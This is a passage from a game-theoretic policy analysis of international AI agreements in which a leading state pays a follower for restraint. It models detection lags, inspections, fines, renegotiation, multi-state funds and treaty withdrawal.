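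An independent fund could make cheating politically damaging. Suppose a law sends part of the tax revenue from AI companies straight to a fund that pays the follower, so a government has to repeal the law in public before it can stop paying. If repeal is as bad for the government as a one-time loss of 10, the cap for a leader with a β of 0.2 and a δ of 0.9 rises from 32.1 to 35.7. The cap rises from 28.5 to 32.8 for a president who can never return after a defeat, but only from 45 to 46 for an unbiased leader with a δ of 0.9. The one-time loss therefore raises the cap most for the governments whose caps were lowest. However, if a campaign against foreign payments became popular, repealing the law could help the government politically.

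Parties that outlive their leaders help if they can discipline a departing president, for instance by controlling money and nominations for the president's allies. They help more if the main parties negotiate the deal together, since that also removes much of the follower's fear of the next election. The deal would probably be less generous, because the more sceptical party has to accept it.

Stronger domestic institutions don't always make foreign promises more credible. Conconi and Perroni (2009) find that international cooperation may be easiest to sustain when governments can't commit themselves at home, especially when their policies have large effects on other countries. One possible reason is that a government's reputations at home and abroad are linked. If cheating the follower would also convince domestic investors that the government breaks its promises, that extra loss would raise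 the cap, as the threat to close the follower's market did. If independent courts and a central bank protect investors whatever the government does, the loss disappears and the cap falls back.

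## Whether cheating is noticed and punished

In the calculations so far, each state saw what the other had done by the end of the round, but real cheating can stay hidden for much longer. A follower could sell restricted machines through a front company or train a model in an undeclared data centre. A leader that owes a percentage of its AI income could under-report that income, and the follower might not find out for years.

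### What a slow response costs

Let T be the detection lag in years. To allow for a lag of any length, let the baseline payoffs arrive continuously, so that 50, 20 and s become amounts per year. Let r be the yearly discount rate plus the yearly chance that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons, since a random ending affects incentives just as impatience does. A gain of 1 a year is then worth 1/r today if it lasts forever and (1 − e^(−rT))/r if it lasts T years.

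A leader that keeps the deal gains 50 − s a year. One that cheats gains 50 a year until the follower responds, and nothing afterwards. It therefore keeps paying only if

(50 − s)/r ≥ 50 × (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

Multiplying by r and rearranging gives **s ≤ b·e^(−rT)**. Until the leader responds, a follower that cheats collects s without bearing its cost, k = 20. The same steps then give **s ≥ k·e^(rT)**.

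If the lag is exactly one round, e^(−rT) is the discount factor and these are the earlier cap and floor. The discount factor in the baseline game therefore reflects both how much a government cares about later years and how long it takes to respond.

The table uses r = 0.35, which could mean a discount rate of 5% and a 30% yearly chance that the relationship ends.

| Detection lag | Smallest lasting payment | Largest lasting payment |
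|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21.8 | 45.8 |
| 6 months | 23.8 | 42.0 |
| 1 year | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| 2 years | none (the follower needs 40.3) | none (the leader will pay 24.8) |

With equal patience and equal lags, the floor meets the cap when rT = 0.458, so no agreement can hold if the lag exceeds about 1.3 years. More patient governments could tolerate longer lags, up to about 4.6 years if both have r = 0.1.

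At r = 0.35, a deal exists as long as the two lags add up to no more than about 2.6 years, even if they are unequal. Suppose the follower responds to a missed payment within three months, but the leader needs two years to discover secret sales. The leader will pay up to 45.8 and the follower needs at least 40.3, so a deal is possible at about twice the follower's cost. The payment is this high partly because the follower is hard to inspect. Inspections that cut the leader's lag to three months would lower the minimum payment to 21.8, which gives the follower some reason to resist them. It has reason to invite inspectors only when its secrecy would otherwise prevent any deal.

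Inspectors find cheating at unpredictable times. If their chance of finding it is constant over time and the average wait is M years, the cap becomes b/(1 + rM). With an average wait of one year, the cap is 37.0, slightly better than the 35.2 for a fixed lag of one year, because some cheaters lose their gains within weeks, while those who escape for a decade get most of their extra money so late that it is worth little today.

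Inspectors also make mistakes. If false alarms end the deal once every ten years on average, they add 0.1 to r. With a one-year lag, the largest lasting payment then falls to 31.9 and the smallest rises to 31.4, which leaves almost no room for an agreement. Bad luck can also look like cheating, for example when a leader owes the follower discoveries but has none to hand over.

### The head start that a cheater keeps

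In the baseline game, a cheater's gains stop when the other side responds. After a hidden training run, however, the cheater keeps the trained AI model. Economists have recently studied this problem for AI, but in models of pausing or slowing development, and neither of the main ones includes a payment from one side to the other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two competing firms that can race or *pace*, meaning advance no faster than safety research. Patience, in the form of a lower discount rate, favours pacing. The danger grows with the gap between AI capability and safety, and racing widens that gap every year, so the worst danger comes in later years, which matter more to a patient firm. If the danger were the same whatever the gap, patience would not affect whether firms that can see each other's progress pace or race.

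Hidden capabilities weaken this result. Suppose a firm can see its rival's internal models only after a lag. Each firm paces until it sees evidence that the other isn't pacing, then races forever. A firm that cheats can race undetected for the whole lag. If safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, a year of secret racing puts the cheater ahead by half a year of full-speed progress. The rival never closes the gap, because both firms then race at the same speed.

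The formula for this case gives the longest lag at which pacing holds. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and the yearly chance of disaster is 7.5% whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing then holds with a lag of up to about 2.7 years at a discount rate of 30%, and up to about 6.3 years at 15%. The level of danger matters even more. If the yearly chance of disaster is 6%, the limit at a discount rate of 30% is less than a year, and below 5% pacing fails at any lag. At 10% or more, the lag doesn't matter, because a firm would keep to the safe speed even if its rival never responded to cheating.

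A lasting head start can also end a deal that shares money. Suppose a follower that cheats in secret gains an advantage worth h a year, which it keeps after the payments stop. The minimum payment it needs then rises from k·e^(rT) to k·e^(rT) + h. At r = 0.35 and a lag of one year, the leader will pay up to 35.2 and the follower needs 28.4 + h, so the deal fails if h is more than 6.8. An undeclared frontier model could easily be worth more than that to a state whose restraint costs it only 20.

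Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. A deal over income would need similar financial disclosure, for instance to auditors who could read the accounts of the leader's AI companies.

Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop development for good, where each would stop if it expected the other to. News of a stop arrives after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, racing for ever can be an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster. When each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, somewhat faster news can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first. Speeding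 up the news further restores the good outcome.

A leader and a follower could get stuck the same way at the start of a deal. The follower wants to be paid before it closes a laboratory, the leader wants the laboratory closed before it pays, and each loses less by waiting when inspectors are good. The agreement therefore has to settle who moves first.

### A response window that shrinks

The time a state has to respond to cheating can also change while everyone keeps the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan models two countries that pause AI development, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Catching up would take longer than the original lag because part of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less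 to copy as the gap closes.

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore takes less time to reach the frozen frontier, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

Inspections have some chance each month of finding a secret programme. If they find it before the follower catches up, the leader resumes development and the two race. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, and 1 if they race. A 32% chance of discovery in time is then enough for deterrence, since the expected payoff from breaking out is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about the 2.5 from keeping the pause. At that detection rate, about two-thirds of secret breakouts would succeed if anyone tried one.

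As the window shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more inspections per month, and both countries have to pay for them.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Once the last figure falls below 1, each country would rather race than continue the pause. This happens at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause, when the window reaches 6.89 months.

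The date is sensitive to the assumptions. It moves to month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, and there is no agreement if they cost twice as much. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, the date moves up to month 14.8. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so those two countries could never agree at the original cost of inspections. Gan presents the numbers as illustrations, and the model leaves out renegotiation. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, although in the same simulation the leader would still be the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts.

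A deal that shares income may require the follower to close its AI programme in return. A payment schedule that was generous enough to deter a secret restart in the first year may no longer be enough in the third, even if nothing visible has changed.

A payment could also make the agreement last longer. Suppose the leader in Gan's example paid the follower 0.2 for complying, out of its own gain of 1.5 from the pause. The follower would have more to lose by cheating, so the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 months to about 5.4, and the agreement would last until about month 26. If the payment were above about 0.24, the leader would gain so little from the pause that the agreement would fail from the start. The leader would also have to actually make the payment, which is the same problem as in the baseline game.

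To deter cheating, a response also has to be one the victim would want to carry out. Under the higher risks in Gan's underlying scenario, a race at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe, so a leader that discovered cheating would rather do nothing. No amount of inspection would then deter cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

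### When both sides would rather resume

If cheating triggers a permanent breakdown, neither state gains by returning to cooperation alone, but the two could recover 30 a year by returning together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that they probably would, because players who think cooperation can work won't give it up for ever after one of them cheats once.

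Farrell and Maskin therefore require more than subgame perfection. An equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never puts the players in a situation that both like less than another situation the same equilibrium could produce. Permanent breakdown fails this test because both players would rather go back to the start. To pass, a punishment must leave the victim at least as well off as normal dealing does, so that the victim refuses to call it off.

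Their theorem gives conditions under which sufficiently patient players can find such punishments. For each player, there must be a pair of actions that holds that player below its normal payoff, even if it responds as well as it can, while giving the other player at least its normal payoff. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistaken step in the proof but showed that the conditions are still correct.

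The baseline game meets these conditions, and the round of penance described earlier is the kind of punishment it needs. The hardest case is a payment of 45 at a discount factor of 0.9, the most the leader will ever pay. If the leader misses a payment, it owes a one-off fine of 45 in the next round, and the follower withholds cooperation until the leader pays. Normal dealing then resumes. The options are worth the following, counting from the round after the cheating.

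| What follows a missed payment | Worth to the leader | Worth to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing resumes at once | 50 | 250 |
| No more dealing, ever | 0 | 0 |
| Fine of 45, then dealing resumes | 0 | 270 |

The follower gets 45 for doing nothing in the round of the fine, but would get only 25 by resuming at once, so it has no reason to forgive early. The fine is exactly as bad for the leader as permanent breakdown. Cheating brings the leader 50 now and nothing afterwards, and keeping the deal is also worth 50, so the leader gains nothing by cheating.

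The follower must withhold cooperation while it waits for the fine. If it kept cooperating, the leader could take another 50 without paying the fine. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, make the same point for games in general, where escalating fines are not self-enforcing and the victim must withhold something.

When the payment is at the cap, only a fine of exactly 45 works. A smaller payment allows a range of fines, which leaves room for error and slow detection. With a payment of 30 and a discount factor of 0.9, the leader would pay a fine of up to 180 to restore the relationship. The smallest fine that deters cheating depends on how long the cheating goes unnoticed.

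| Rounds of cheating before the follower responds | Smallest fine that deters the leader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 92 |
| 4 | 137 |
| 5 | 188, more than the leader would pay |

A fine that suits a missed transfer would be far too small for four years of under-reported income, so an agreement should tie the fine to how long the cheating lasts.

Fines also limit the damage from false alarms. A mistaken fine loses one round of cooperation, worth 30, while a trigger strategy would end all future cooperation. But at a payment of 45, the follower gains 20 from every fine it collects. That gain makes the punishment believable, but it also gives the follower a reason to invent accusations, so the two states would probably need a third party to decide whether cheating had occurred.

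Baliga and Evans also consider a stricter standard, under which players could switch to any other credible agreement they both preferred. They prove that when players can pay each other, sufficiently patient ones can meet this standard and still get nearly all the gains from cooperating. Their proof assumes that in every round each player can pay more than three times the largest payoff at stake. The leader in the baseline game, with an income of 150 and payments of 45, would just about qualify, but the follower might not. Without such payments, renegotiation limits cooperation in many games. Economists still disagree about how to model renegotiation, which *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls a longstanding challenge.

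Baliga and Evans also concede that a player facing a heavy fine might refuse to pay because it seems unfair, even at a cost to itself. In an AI deal, the leader's government would have to ask its legislature for 45 in the same year that the follower was withholding its machines. In experiments, people carried out only about half of their threats, which suggests that the follower might not carry out its threat either.

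### More than two states

If a rival's restraint makes many countries safer, several rich states may want to buy it together, but each would rather the others paid. Suppose 20 states can each put 20 a year into a common fund that pays followers, and each contribution is worth 8 to every one of the 20 states. If all contribute, each state gains 8 × 20 − 20 = 140 a year.

Now suppose that any state may leave, and that the remaining members then do whatever is best for them as a group. A group of two won't contribute, because each would pay 20 for benefits of 16. A group of three will, because each gets 24. Nobody leaves a group of three, since the other two would then stop contributing. But a member of any larger group gains by leaving, because the others keep contributing, so it saves 20 and loses only 8. The fund therefore settles at three members out of 20, each gaining 4.

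Scott Barrett concluded in 1994 that a self-enforcing environmental treaty can have many members when cooperation achieves little more than states would achieve separately, but tends to be small when cooperation would achieve a lot. For example, if each contribution is worth only 1.2 to every state, a group needs 17 members before they gain by contributing. Seventeen will join, but each gains just 0.4 a year, and even full membership would bring each only 4.

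This result assumes that the remaining members respond to a departure only by looking after themselves. In a repeated game they can also punish it, but if the other 19 punished one cheater by no longer contributing, each would lose most of its 140 and want to resume. A smaller punishment works better, such as requiring the cheater to contribute for one round while two named members do not. Each of the two gains 4 compared with a round in which everyone contributes, so neither wants to waive the punishment, and the cheater loses 16 after gaining 12 by cheating. All 20 states can then keep contributing if their discount factor is at least 0.75. However, the other members also lose 16 in the punishment round and might try to pay the two to contribute.

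More members can make cooperation easier to sustain when one leader pays several followers. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and a second follower's cooperation costs it 20 and brings the leader only 30. The leader would pay this follower at most 24, but the follower needs 25, so the two can't reach a deal on their own. If both followers stop cooperating whenever the leader cheats either of them, the leader's benefit from the two together is 80, so it will pay them up to 0.8 × 80 = 64 in total, and they need only 50. The extra amount the leader would pay the first follower covers the second follower's shortfall. This arrangement requires each follower to know what the leader owes and pays the other, so it fails if the leader makes secret side deals.

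News of cheating will reach some members before others. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach (2015)* describes a method that Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers developed for this problem. Every member waits out the longest possible delay before responding, so that all act on the same evidence. In the detection-lag formula, T is then the lag of the slowest member, so admitting a state with poor intelligence can delay everyone's response.

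Barrett's result also depends on allowing only one group to form. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, August 2026) lets countries sign agreements in stages, with smaller blocs joining to form larger ones. It compares agreements that can end only by consent with agreements that any member can end alone, as most treaties allow. Under both rules, an agreement that covers every country lasts once it is reached, however patient the countries are. This is because ending it would bring back a situation that some member could have brought about one step earlier, and a country that wanted that outcome would not have signed.

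Reaching such an agreement is harder. Heitzig proves that countries reach one when they are impatient, when there are only three of them, or when each cares more about its share of the extra total than about how they divide the gains. Otherwise blocs might keep forming and dissolving, although whether that can happen under the paper's final assumptions is an open question. The difficult case is when countries are very patient, for much the same reason as in Fearon's model of two states.

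In Heitzig's model, countries carry out an agreement for as long as it is in force, and transfers between them have no upper limit. The lasting agreement is therefore safe from members who leave openly, but the model does not cover members who stay and cheat.

### Leaving openly

Nobody in the baseline game wants to leave openly, because a leader that announces its departure loses 50 − s a year and gains nothing. Leaving openly becomes attractive when circumstances change, for example when the leader needs the follower less.

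Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so this would give members time to respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, only about 28% had a notice period of four months or less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also let a state withdraw if it gave notice, but it had to explain which extraordinary events had forced it to.

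The same reasoning leads to a different answer for a deal that pays a follower to close its laboratories. The follower needs enough notice to rebuild them, which could take years if its engineers have left.

A notice period also creates a known final date, so the deal would unravel as soon as the leader announced its departure. The two states therefore need an incentive from outside the relationship to honor the notice period, such as a deposit at least as large as the remaining payments, or the leader's reputation with other treaty partners. Reputation seems to have been enough when the United States gave six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States had no large payments to make in those months.

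If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if all parties consent, if they meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances excuses withdrawal only if the parties did not foresee it and it transforms their remaining obligations. A leader that no longer needed the follower would have trouble using that excuse, since anyone could have foreseen the change.

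No court could make the leader stay, but these rules affect whether other states treat its departure as a lawful exit or as cheating. States can disagree about this for a long time. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and according to Finke the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. If followers have agreed to stop cooperating whenever the leader cheats any of them, such a dispute could divide them over whether to punish the leader.
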